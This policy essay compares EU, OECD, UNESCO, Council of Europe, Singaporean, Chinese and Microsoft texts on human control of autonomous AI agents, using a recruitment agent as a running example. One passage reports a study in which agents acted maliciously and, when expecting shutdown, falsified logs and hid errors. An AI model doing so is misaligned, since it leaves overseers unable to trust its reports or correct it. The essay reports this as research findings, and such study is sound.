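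In January 2025 Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights, told the Committee that she was determined to push for legislation on AI at work, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence at work*. The Committee was still pressing the issue in March 2026, when it adopted an opinion on algorithmic management that combined a "principle of human control" with early involvement of workers (EESC, 2026). It also argued that employers' existing safety duties already cover risks such as constant monitoring and heavier workloads.

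The 2017 opinion met little opposition and the later one met a lot, most likely because the first presented employers with a principle to accept, while the later one called for legislation.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a company version of the idea, a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the code's single overriding objective is that humans must retain meaningful control over AI. Microsoft cited recent hacking campaigns by AI agents as proof that there was "no time to waste".

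Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI ranks human control above finishing a task. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways humans can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. If an agent is told to fill 80 interview slots by Friday and can only do so by getting around a block on the applicants' files, under the draft it should leave the slots empty.

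Microsoft was not yet using the draft to train any model. It released the draft for public consultation and planned to publish a revised version in late 2026, to guide the development of models from 2027. So no agent's behaviour can yet show whether the code works.

If it did work, it would mainly strengthen authority over a running system. It could also help a works council that has forbidden an agent to reject applicants, since such a ban has little effect if the agent finds a way around it. But a model that reliably accepts shutdown will also run again when a manager restarts it the next morning. Its obedience also doesn't settle whether the employer should have bought it. Microsoft sells AI to employers, and many of them are unlikely to decide against buying it because of Microsoft's code of conduct.

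### Strong on paper

As worded, human-in-command is the strongest of the European formulas, because it is the only one that plainly includes the option of not using a system at all. Rules on oversight apply to systems that somebody has already decided to use. If the best decision is not to let an agent reject people, supervising its rejections better is a poor substitute.

Withholding a permission also suits autonomous agents better than closer supervision does. The time needed to review an agent's decisions grows with their number, and agents are getting faster. Withholding a permission takes one meeting and covers both this year's 320 rejections and next year's. An inspector can also verify it by checking whether the agent's account can send rejections.

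The objection is that the formula doesn't specify who is in command, what procedure applies or what remedy is available. Muller used "us" to mean society. The Committee also had governments, unions and individual workers in mind, and the 2019 definition fits the managers who bought the agent at least as well as any of these. The phrase sets no rule for whom an employer must ask, by when, or what happens if those people refuse. If the employer asks nobody, a rejected applicant can't rely on "human-in-command" in court.

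An advisory committee could not be expected to set out a procedure in one sentence, and the Committee did ask elsewhere for consultation duties and, in 2021, for a way to complain about harmful AI systems. Those proposals would work just as well without the phrase "human-in-command", which has very little effect on its own. Mallia and the ETUC could both endorse the phrase while disagreeing about whether the EU needed another law.

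Deciding against a machine also gets harder over time, and a better text would not entirely solve this problem. An employer can choose freely before buying the recruitment agent. Two years later, the people who used to read applications have left or forgotten how, a loss of skills that the Committee predicted in 2017. The managers can still decide to stop using the agent, but they would have to hire recruiters first.

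## Override and human determination in OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts

Since May 2024, the OECD's AI principles have included a clause on overriding, repairing and retiring AI systems, though an employer that no longer has human recruiters will struggle to retire its recruitment agent. UNESCO and Council of Europe texts also address how far people may hand decisions to a machine. The texts from all three organisations are meant for many more countries than the EU's, but they are legally weaker. The only treaty among them has not yet entered into force.

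### What the OECD changed in 2024

The OECD has revised its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) twice. In November 2023 it updated only the definition of an AI system, and in May 2024 it changed the principles.

| Subject | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Example of a human safeguard | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| Risks that safeguards should address | None listed | Misuse, and use outside the intended purpose |
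| Override, repair and decommissioning | No clause | Mechanisms "should be in place, as appropriate" |
| Traceability of data, processes and decisions | Under robustness, security and safety | Under accountability |
| Risk management | At each phase of the system's life | The same, plus co-operation with suppliers and users, as appropriate |

The change in the first row probably matters little, although the new wording looks weaker. Determining something means settling it, whereas a person can oversee a decision that somebody else settles. An employee who watches 320 rejections go by on a dashboard arguably oversees all of them without determining any. But in both versions the phrase follows "such as", so a company could pick a different safeguard, and both versions mention only a capacity, which nobody has to use. The OECD's list of reasons for the revision doesn't mention the change.

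The clause on override is the real addition. It applies when an AI system risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". Mechanisms should then ensure that such systems can be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Suppose again that the agent marks down anyone who has spent time out of work:

- *Override:* the employee reverses one rejection and invites that person to an interview. The agent rejects the next applicant with the same gap.
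- *Repair:* the software company removes the rule. Later applicants benefit, but someone still has to go back to those whom the agent has already rejected.
- *Decommissioning:* the employer retires the agent. "Safely" matters here, because the agent has booked 80 interviews and paid half of the month's invoices, and someone has to take over both jobs.

"And/or" leaves the choice among these to whoever installs the mechanism. "As appropriate" may leave even more open, because it could mean either that every system needs some such mechanism and the context determines which, or that the context determines whether a system needs one at all. An employer that doesn't want to pay for a repair will prefer the second reading.

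The OECD supplied no test of what is appropriate, though some flexibility is unavoidable in a text covering both spam filters and power stations. The clause also doesn't specify who should act. The neighbouring clause on human agency is addressed to "AI actors", meaning anyone with an active role in a system's life. The OECD calls on them to implement all the principles "according to their respective roles", so the software company and the employer can each expect the other to install the override.

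It is also unclear who must find the behaviour "undesired". An employee who agrees with the rule about career gaps will see nothing to correct, and the applicants would have to argue that the harm to them was undue.

The OECD described the clause as stronger than it is. Its announcement of the revision refers to "robust mechanisms and safeguards", but the clause has only "mechanisms". Its background note says override, repair and decommissioning should happen "by human interaction", words the clause also omits. A second AI system that monitors the agent and shuts it down would therefore comply. Automated shutdown may be sensible for an agent that acts faster than anyone can read, but it is hardly human agency.

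### Can people determine to delegate everything?

UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence uses the word "determination", which the OECD dropped. Two of its paragraphs come under the heading "Human oversight and determination". According to UNESCO, all 193 of its member states adopted the Recommendation.

Under paragraph 35, states should ensure that people can trace ethical and legal responsibility at every stage of an AI system's life to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". Legal entities include companies, and "existing" seems intended to rule out creating a new legal status for the software. The paragraph also extends human oversight beyond oversight by individuals to include "inclusive public oversight".

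The employer in the example can easily meet this standard because its name is on every rejection email. Applicants can then identify who is responsible for the decision, but the employer can still reject them without anyone reading their applications.

Under paragraph 36 of the UNESCO text, people may sometimes choose to rely on AI because it is effective, but the choice to "cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". The paragraph also says that an AI system can never replace "ultimate human responsibility and accountability" and that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

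Suppose a manager signs a form that lets the agent decide everything, including whom to reject, whom to pay, which criteria to use and when to change them. A human chose to cede control, but it is unclear whether that choice counts as human determination of the 320 rejections.

There is a reasonable case that delegated decisions count as human determination, because people constantly delegate without giving up their authority. Someone who sets up a standing order at a bank has decided on each monthly payment, even if they are asleep when the money leaves the account. If delegation never counted, paragraph 36 would make no sense, because it expressly allows people to cede control.

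The case against a form that covers everything rests partly on the words "in limited contexts", since such a form has no limits. But this restriction is easy to get around because UNESCO has no rule for adding up the contexts. A manager who hands over recruitment in January, invoices in February and customer refunds in March has made a limited decision each time, but by April the agent runs most of the office.

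Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, on proportionality, gives a better answer. In it, UNESCO called for "final human determination" in matters of life and death, and for any decision whose effects are "irreversible or difficult to reverse". The manager signed before the agent made any decisions, so the signature can't have been the final step in them. At least for decisions of this kind, delegating everything does not count as human determination.

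Some of the agent's decisions become harder to reverse with time. The employer can undo a rejection, but this becomes much harder once somebody else takes the job. A large payment to a fraudster may be unrecoverable within an hour. UNESCO's test could therefore require a person to approve some invoices, even though the AI Act's high-risk list leaves out that half of the agent's work.

Paragraph 26 also says people should justify the choice to use AI at all. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, should not violate human rights, and should have "rigorous scientific foundations". A manager who approved an agent because a competitor had bought the same one would have trouble showing that the choice met any of these conditions.

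Autonomous agents can pass part of their work to other agents, which UNESCO's drafters may not have had in mind. If the recruitment agent hands reference checks to a second system, a machine has decided to cede control. Read strictly, paragraph 36 rules this out unless a person has approved it, which would be a useful limit on agents. The manager could still get round it by approving all such transfers in advance.

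On the most defensible reading, a decision to delegate counts as human determination only if it has limits and people can still revoke it. The second condition is not explicit in paragraph 36, although the word "remains" suggests it. An employer that no longer has recruiters could formally revoke its delegation of hiring, but would have no recruiters to take over the work.

The words "as a rule" allow exceptions to the rule on life and death decisions. Weapons are the obvious reason for having such a rule. An implanted defibrillator shows why it needs exceptions, because the device has only seconds to shock a failing heart and nobody would want it to wait for human approval.

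The Recommendation's most practical sentence for the rejected applicants is in paragraph 38, on transparency. It says people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and to make submissions to "a designated staff member" who can review and correct it. An inspector could check whether the employer has such a person, but UNESCO has no inspectors.

### How human review disappeared from a treaty

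The Council of Europe's convention would be binding on the states that join it. In the treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, Articles 7, 8 and 9 all begin with the same formula, that each party "shall adopt or maintain measures". The measures have different aims:

- Article 7: to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" when people develop and use AI;
- Article 8: to ensure that "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" exist, tailored to the context and the risks;
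- Article 9: to make sure that someone answers for any harm that AI does to human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The word "maintain" in this formula allows states to rely on laws and mechanisms they already have, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). A government that considers its existing laws sufficient could therefore join without passing a new one.

The explanatory report lists audits, certification, regulators, public consultations and education programmes as possible forms of oversight under Article 8. It only encourages states to make sure that these mechanisms include human oversight, so Article 8 doesn't require a person to watch the agent, either.

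*Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?* (Amoroso, 2025) describes the much stronger proposals that the drafters started with. In December 2021, a preparatory committee proposed a mandatory right to human review of public-sector decisions that an AI system takes or informs. The first draft of the treaty, in June 2022, contained a right to human review, a right to know that one is dealing with a machine, and the option, where appropriate, of dealing with a person instead.

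By July 2023 the draft no longer included the right to human review. By December the option of dealing with a person had also been removed, leaving only a bracketed mention of the "importance of human review/oversight". The final text omits that mention too. Article 15 still requires states to make "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" available where AI significantly affects human rights. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people are told when they are interacting with a machine.

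The drafting group met in private, so the official record doesn't show who wanted these changes. Amoroso cites reports that the United States opposed any binding language on human involvement, and that other negotiators gave way to win signatures from outside Europe. The Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights had asked for an explicit right to human review, and its Parliamentary Assembly voted unanimously to ask that one be restored.

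The Council of Europe's explanatory report still covers human oversight, in a passage that suits autonomous agents better than anything in the OECD's or UNESCO's principles. Where an AI system makes or substantially informs decisions that affect human rights, the guarantees should include human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should have "built-in operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". The people who oversee it should have the necessary competence, training and authority.

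The part about constraints is the opposite of the OECD's override, since it limits what the machine can undo. In practice, this means giving an agent an email account that can't send rejections, rather than telling it not to send them. An agent may misread or ignore an instruction, but the account restriction works whatever the agent decides.

The passage isn't law, though. The Council of Europe stated in the report that the document is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Amoroso concludes that a court could use it to clarify an ambiguous article, and that Article 15 is vague enough to need clarifying. But the drafters wrote "should", so the passage makes human oversight the preferred safeguard but doesn't require it.

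Amoroso argues that a duty of human oversight nevertheless follows from existing human rights law, under which states must actively protect people's rights as well as refrain from violating them. AI systems make errors that a person could catch, because people and machines fail in different ways. Amoroso attributes this difference to machines' inability to understand what they process, but the argument doesn't need that claim, since a reviewer who makes different errors can catch some of the machine's errors whether or not it understands.

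The argument would help the applicants if a court accepted it, because it doesn't depend on the new treaty. They would first have to show that a human right was at stake, such as protection from discrimination, and then that a person would have caught the mistake. They couldn't show that a person would have caught it if the reviewer agreed with the rule about career gaps.

### Exemptions and ratifications

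The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development is exempt until a system is available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A software company could test the recruitment agent on last year's applications without falling under the convention, but probably not on current applicants who receive real rejections.

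The convention's treatment of private companies matters more to the employer. The convention applies if a city council runs the recruitment agent or a private firm runs it on the council's behalf. For other private employers, each state must "address risks and impacts" but may choose how, and must declare its choice. PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, has always held that a binding treaty should cover private actors.

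The declarations published so far differ on how the treaty will apply to private actors, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will implement the treaty through the AI Act, so a private employer's duties under the convention in the EU are those in the Act, whose rules for recruitment systems have been postponed.

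Few signatories have ratified the convention. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October, the Dutch database still listed no other ratification.

The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three member states. If all four did so before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

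Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI comes close to the "if" in human-in-command, meaning the decision whether to use AI at all. Each state that is party to the convention must assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The assessment is mandatory, but the state decides for itself what is incompatible, and it may conclude that nothing is.

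### Singapore's checkpoints

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, the voluntary text that covers the design of agents in the most detail. The framework is guidance for companies that deploy agents, and they face no penalty for ignoring it.

Under the framework, a company should choose suitable tasks for an agent before deploying it and limit its autonomy and its access to tools and data. The company should then define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's proposed actions, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones. The framework also covers testing, monitoring and training for the people who use the agent.

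*Example: the employer gives the agent permission to read applications and book interviews. The agent can draft a rejection, but the email stays in a queue until the employee releases it. It can pay an invoice by itself up to €10,000, and anything larger goes to the accounts department.*

A checkpoint makes UNESCO's "final human determination" a specific step in the agent's work, with a named person responsible for it. But the employee again has to read 320 rejections, and the checkpoint achieves little if approving them becomes a habit.

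Singapore's approach also addresses the delegation puzzle fairly well. The manager still delegates, but has to write down what the agent may do and where it must stop, which makes it difficult to delegate everything without noticing. But a company can still choose to set no checkpoints.

### What the monitoring measures

Monitoring of these texts mostly covers governments. The OECD expects governments that adhere to its recommendation to do their best to implement it. In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) reported to its governing Council on how they had implemented the recommendation and whether it was still relevant. It concluded that adherents were implementing the recommendation, which was widely disseminated and a useful reference for national policymaking.

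That is reasonable evidence that governments have used the principles. The thousand or so policy initiatives the OECD had counted by 2023 also support this conclusion. Neither shows that an employer has given an applicant a reviewer, or that anyone has installed an override because of the 2024 clause. The review could not have tested that clause, because the OECD used the review to propose the revision that introduced it.

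UNESCO's main tool is its Readiness Assessment Methodology, which a country uses to examine its own laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. It can show that a country has no authority capable of supervising AI. But it assesses countries, not individual agents, so a country can be fully ready by this measure even if every agent in it runs without supervision.

Reports under the G7's Hiroshima process deal more directly with actual products. The G7, a group of large, wealthy democracies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. These voluntary self-reports can show that a developer tests its models or has a procedure for incidents, but not that it does so because of the code. They also cover only those who build advanced AI systems, not the employer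 who decides whether the agent may reject people.

None of these monitoring schemes is designed to detect whether the principles changed how employers deploy AI. One way to do so would be to compare what agents are allowed to do at similar employers in countries that did and did not adopt a policy based on the principles. The OECD recommends that governments develop internationally comparable indicators of AI deployment, which could include an indicator of agents' permissions.

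The Council of Europe's convention has stronger oversight provisions on paper. Each party must set up an independent mechanism to oversee compliance, with adequate powers and resources, and must report on its measures within two years of joining. If the treaty enters into force in April 2027, the first reports will be due by April 2029. The OECD's next review is due by May 2029. By then, few of the agents that companies deployed in 2026 are likely to still be in use.

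## "People-centred" and "controllable" AI in Chinese rules

China's opinions of May 2026 are about agents, unlike the OECD, UNESCO and Council of Europe texts, which deal with AI in general. The opinions use two terms that Chinese officials had already applied to AI for years, "people-centred" and "controllable". Neither term means quite the same as its nearest European counterpart.

### Whose welfare, whose control

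"People-centred" is the usual English translation of *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), literally "taking people as the root". In its 2021 ethical norms, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee placed the term under human welfare, alongside respect for human rights, better livelihoods and a greater "sense of gain", and dealt with control in a separate clause. To that extent, the term resembles "human-centric".

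But the committee also asked for "priority to the public interest", which makes the Chinese term more collective. It gave no rule for resolving conflicts between the public interest and individual rights. Suppose AI recruitment agents fill vacancies across a city a month sooner but shut several thousand people out of work by applying a crude rule about career gaps. An official could cite "people-centred" to defend or oppose the agents.

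"Controllable" is *kekong* (可控). The government's 2019 principles for AI, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) published in English, were meant to ensure the "safety, reliability and controllability of AI". When explaining the opinions to the press, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, quoted Xi Jinping using almost the same three words (bilingual transcript in Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development*, 2026). The first principle in the opinions is "safety and controllability". "People-centred" appears once, at the start of the chapter on security.

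The term "controllable" doesn't specify who controls the AI, whereas "human-in-command" at least refers to a human. The opinions divide control among users, who keep the final decision; developers, who build in limits on agents' behaviour; and regulators, who decide where agents may work in sensitive sectors.

The state's control goes beyond safety. Under the opinions, agents should comply with "mainstream societal values" as well as the law. Geopolitechs also finds a strong emphasis on "indigenous controllability", meaning that China's agents should not depend on foreign chips and software. Control also extends to ownership. According to the policy summary *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, China's foreign-investment reviewers blocked the foreign purchase of Manus, which makes agents, just over two weeks before the opinions appeared.

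China's rules on AI ethics reviews show the same mixture. The draft required reviewers to confirm that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order", according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The government issued the final version in April 2026. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, describes it as largely unchanged.

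Control by the user and control by the state can therefore conflict. Suppose an employer tells its agent to email all its suppliers a petition against a local official, and the agent refuses because its developer has blocked political messages. The employer has lost control of the agent at that moment, but the state has not. This would be an odd result under the European definition of human-in-command, but such an agent is controllable in the Chinese sense.

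### A right to suspend

The committee's 2021 clause on control is one of the most emphatic in the main texts. Humans should have "fully autonomous decision-making rights". They may accept or refuse an AI service, leave an interaction at any time and, in the English translation, "terminate AI system operations at any time".

The Chinese wording is weaker. The official text, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), uses 中止 (*zhongzhi*), which normally means "suspend", rather than 终止, which is pronounced the same way but means "terminate". A right to suspend the recruitment agent does not necessarily include a right to keep it switched off.

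It's also unclear who holds this right. The Chinese text gives it to *renlei* (人类), which means human beings in general. The employee, the manager and the 320 rejected applicants all qualify, and they may want different things. The committee gave no way to decide which of them can stop the agent.

Some later articles are more practical. Suppliers should tell users that a product uses AI, offer them a simple way to leave the AI mode, plan how to compensate for losses, and be ready to help the parties concerned intervene in a system. Users should assess a product beforehand, consider the interests of everyone it affects, and respect other people's right not to use AI.

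On a generous reading, the Chinese norms mean that the employer should consider the applicants before buying the agent, and have a person read the application of anyone who objects to its use. This comes close to leaving people the decision whether to use a machine at all, as the European Economic and Social Committee wanted. But applicants can't enforce the norms, and the Chinese committee let companies, universities and authorities choose whether to write more detailed ones.

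The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* linked the norms to Beijing's campaign against the power of large technology companies. This would explain why so many of the provisions concern customers' freedom to stop using a service. Those provisions are less useful to job applicants when an employer uses such a service to process their applications.

### Three classes of decision

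Item 6 of the 2026 opinions is the part that bears most directly on autonomous agents. It divides decisions into three classes. Suppose the employer in the running example opens an office in Shanghai and uses the same agent there. Its work might fall into the classes as follows:

| Class of decision | Wording in translation | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved to the user | "reserved exclusively for users" | Rejecting an applicant; changing the selection criteria |
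| Needing authorisation | "requiring user authorization" | Paying a large invoice |
| Left to the agent | "autonomous agent decisions" | Choosing a time for an interview |

Another employer could sort the same tasks quite differently, because the regulators named the classes but wrote almost nothing about what belongs in each. They said the boundaries between the classes should be clear, but did not draw them or specify who should. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at the industry ministry, overstated the document's precision when he told the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, that it "explicitly defined" the boundary between agents and users for the first time at national level (Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*).

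The reserved class could still be an advance on UNESCO's text, which lets a manager delegate one limited task after another until the agent runs the office. If rejecting applicants were a reserved decision, the employer could not delegate it to the agent, even with a manager's signature. This works only if someone other than the employer decides which decisions are reserved. If the software company lets each customer classify its own decisions in a settings menu, a reserved decision is only one that the customer has not yet chosen to delegate.

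The opinions list 19 uses that officials want to encourage, which gives some hints about what they would reserve for humans. In government offices, agents are to assist with approvals. In the courts, they may organise case materials, enter information, review evidence and draft documents, but the list doesn't mention giving judgment. That matches existing practice, as the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford finds that China's justice system consistently presents AI as an aid to efficiency, not a replacement for judicial discretion.

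There is no such hint for private employers. The entry on human resources covers public employment services, skills training, social insurance, labour arbitration and unpaid wages, but not hiring by companies.

Item 6 also gives users "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority over autonomous agent actions", even for decisions left to the agent. Pan described this as a right of veto, but a veto is useful only if the user can exercise it in time.

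*Example: the agent pays a supplier at 2 a.m., and the employee reads the log at 9 a.m. The employee now knows about the payment and can decide that it was wrong, but the supplier turns out to be a fraudster and the money has gone.*

If nobody can undo an action, the user can have the final decision only before the agent acts, so the action belongs in the class that needs authorisation. Read this way, the clause would let agents act without approval only when a user can reverse the action. An agent could choose an interview time by itself, but large payments and many rejections would need approval first, much as under UNESCO's test for decisions that are hard to reverse. This would limit autonomous agents considerably more than the OECD's clause on overriding them does. However, this interpretation rests on one sentence, and the regulators have not drawn this conclusion themselves.

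The right to know also has a weakness, since the user often depends on the agent's records. A study by the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, summarised by Concordia AI, tested ten leading models as agents in dilemmas where only a malicious action could complete the task. Eight of the ten had misbehaviour rates above 65%. Agents that expected a shutdown falsified logs and hid their errors. The researchers built these situations to tempt the agents, so the rates don't describe ordinary office work. Still, an employer would be unwise to rely on a log that the agent can edit. The opinions suggest exploring blockchain records, which are hard to alter, for important uses.

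A bigger problem for the 400 applicants is that the recruitment agent's user is the employer, not them, so only the employer gets the right to know and the final decision. The applicants would have to rely on China's privacy law, which includes a right to refuse certain automated decisions.

### Filing, testing and recall

In "sensitive sectors and key industries", item 11 gives control to the state. The internet regulator and the authority for the sector are to determine where agents may be used, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls:

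- *Filing* means that a company registers its agent with an authority.
- *Testing* means that someone checks how the agent behaves, which a filing form can't show.
- *A recall* means that the company withdraws a faulty version from customers who already have it, as a carmaker would with faulty brakes.

After a bad update, a recall would reach every employer using that version of the agent, whereas a stop button only lets an alert employee stop one agent at one company.

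By determining permitted uses, the regulators would also decide whether anyone may use an agent for a given task. The European Economic and Social Committee wanted governments, employers and unions to decide that together. The Chinese opinions don't mention unions, but they let regulators keep agents out of a particular use across a whole industry, which no German works council can do.

The running example would probably avoid these requirements. The regulators did not list the sensitive sectors, but they named "office work" as a lower-risk field, where companies assess their own compliance, report information and follow industry rules. Screening job applications and paying invoices are both office tasks. Geopolitechs expects a general office agent to need mainly user authorisation, privacy protection and logs, and agents for medical diagnosis, financial risk control or the courts to need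 much more. The EU, by contrast, treats recruitment as high-risk in every sector.

Some Chinese lawyers would prefer an approach closer to the EU's. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a basic AI law that lists employment among its high-risk activities, as Concordia AI reports. It is one of three such academic drafts. The same month, two articles in state media argued against passing a general AI law yet.

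### What happened on 15 July 2026

In the full translation by Geopolitechs, the opinions contain no starting date, no penalties and no description of what would count as a breach. Even the 2021 ethical norms have a clause that brings them into effect on publication. The legal force of the opinions has caused some confusion, but the text does not support a claim that they became enforceable on 15 July 2026.

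The opinions mostly assign work to the government. The three bodies are to co-ordinate, refine supporting policies and monitor progress, and under item 5 officials are to speed up research into regulations on agents. Filing, testing and recalls are to follow existing "laws, regulations, regulatory requirements, and security standards", so an authority would need a legal basis outside the opinions to order a recall.

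A separate set of rules, the Interim Measures for the Administration of Artificial Intelligence Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, took effect on 15 July. They cover humanlike AI, such as companion chatbots. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao presents the ethics guidelines, the opinions on agents and the humanlike AI rules as three developments of July 2026, although the opinions date from May.

Other descriptions of Chinese law also separate them. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* lists the areas the current framework covers, and agents are not among them: recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the Chinese legal term for deepfakes and similar content), generative AI, labelling, ethics and humanlike services. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* covers a government document of the same type and calls it industrial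 policy.

The opinions are therefore policy guidance, and a company would not break the law just by ignoring item 6. Companies in China still have good reason to read them, because the bodies that issued them already enforce binding rules and can write new ones.

### Why Doubao and Qwen withdrew their agents

In early July 2026, two of China's biggest consumer AI apps announced that they were closing their agent features. Doubao, owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, told users on a Friday night that its agents would go offline on 15 July. The next morning, Alibaba's Qwen said it would disable "humanlike interactive agents and user-created agent functions" on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*).

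Many of the "agents" on both apps would fall outside the working definition of an autonomous agent, so the evidence that a Chinese rule has restricted autonomous agents is weaker here than it first appears. Users could turn a general chatbot into a named assistant, a tutor, a role-playing character or a companion with a fixed personality. Some of these had particular skills, but a character with a name and a tone of voice need not plan or carry out anything.

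The rules that took effect on 15 July apply to services that imitate human personality and communication to provide "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude customer-service bots, workplace assistants, and tools for education and research, unless these also offer that kind of interaction. According to Ma and Zhang, platforms must have anti-addiction systems, verify the identity of minors, and review content strictly. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member.

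Autonomy doesn't affect whether a service is covered. A companion that can't send email is covered if people form a bond with it, but the recruitment agent, which can reject 320 people overnight, is not covered unless it also offers them emotional support.

The drafters removed the provision that came closest to requiring human control. Concordia AI reports that the December 2025 draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expresses thoughts of suicide. The final rules replaced this with a duty to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI describes the removed requirements as hard for the industry to implement at scale.

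Neither company publicly blamed the rules, as far as the press reports show. Doubao attributed its decision to "product function adjustments". The industry commentator Liu Dingding told Ma and Zhang that several factors might be involved, including compliance, preventing abuse by third parties, and spending less on businesses with limited commercial prospects. Some users on the social network Weibo also saw a shift towards efficiency, while others complained about losing a long-standing companion.

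The timing suggests that the new rules contributed to the closures, though the commercial explanation is also plausible. Two competitors are unlikely to have chosen, by chance, to close the same product on the day the rules took effect. Qwen also closed its humanlike agents first and named them separately. But the rules don't explain why both companies closed so much more than companions. Perhaps both explanations are right, and checking a huge collection of user-made characters for emotional interaction would have cost more than the collection earned.

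So a binding rule probably changed how two companies deployed a product, but it limited companionship rather than autonomy. A rule about autonomy would presumably have led the companies to remove permissions, for instance by requiring a user's approval before an agent paid for something. Instead, in June, the month before the closure, ByteDance launched a paid version of Doubao with agent capabilities, as the *Global Times* reported.

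Other removals were also mostly about content. On 26 June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 non-compliant agents from platforms. Ma and Zhang mention agents that promoted sports gambling, and describe wider problems with fake official accounts, vulgar role play and unauthorised collection of personal data. Removals on this scale show that Chinese regulators can act against agents when they want to. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also reports tougher enforcement during the year and attributes it to the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, but neither this enforcement nor the removals concern who makes the final decision.

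### Fault in court

A rejected applicant might do better in court. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on disputes involving AI. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion is a judicial policy document and creates no new law, but carries considerable practical authority because it guides courts nationwide in applying existing laws.

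Under the court's general rule, a person harmed by an AI system must usually prove that somebody was at fault. The court chose this rule partly to avoid discouraging innovation with excessive liability. AI itself bears no responsibility, so the fault must lie with those who develop, provide or use it. In assessing fault, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the parties did to prevent harm, and how well they could foresee and control those risks.

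Suppose applicants sue two employers over the rule about career gaps. The first employer gave the agent the power to reject people, never tested the criteria and hasn't opened the dashboard since spring. The second had someone reread 30 rejections every week and corrected the criteria twice. If Chinese law protects applicants against this kind of rejection at all, the first employer faces a much greater legal risk. The opinion makes supervision useful as a defence, though it doesn't require either employer to supervise the agent.

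Its effect on autonomy is harder to predict. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that, under the court's official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. This gives the software company a reason to limit what its agent can do without approval. The employer has a weaker reason to want such limits, or even an incentive to prefer the more autonomous product, because the software company would then bear more of the responsibility.

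The applicant will have difficulty proving fault without access to the agent's logs. Courts may order a developer to produce records of its training data in copyright cases, but Zhao does not mention a similar rule for people who challenge an automated decision. The route to liability is simpler for harmful content. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that a provider can be liable if it is told that its system has produced content infringing someone's rights and fails to act in time. This rule is unlikely to help the applicant, since a rejection email would probably not count as infringing content.

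### Standards and promises

A week after the court's opinion, the government issued version 3.0 of its Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework. The 2024 version covered the risks of AI and its applications, and the next version added effects on society such as job losses. Version 3.0 focuses more on agents and robots. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), described the framework as a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may use.

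Technical standards could set more precise requirements. Concordia AI describes a 90-page report from TC260, a major Chinese standards body, that identifies 11 security threats from agents and proposes eight new standards. The report's suggested protections include "behavioral scope and autonomy constraints" and mechanisms for intervening in a system. These are much closer to a working limit than "always under human control" is, because engineers can build and test them.

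China's first national standard for connecting AI agents with one another gives them digital identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). An identity could help trace a bad payment to the agent that made it, but it can't stop the payment. One purpose of the standard is to encourage more companies to adopt agents.

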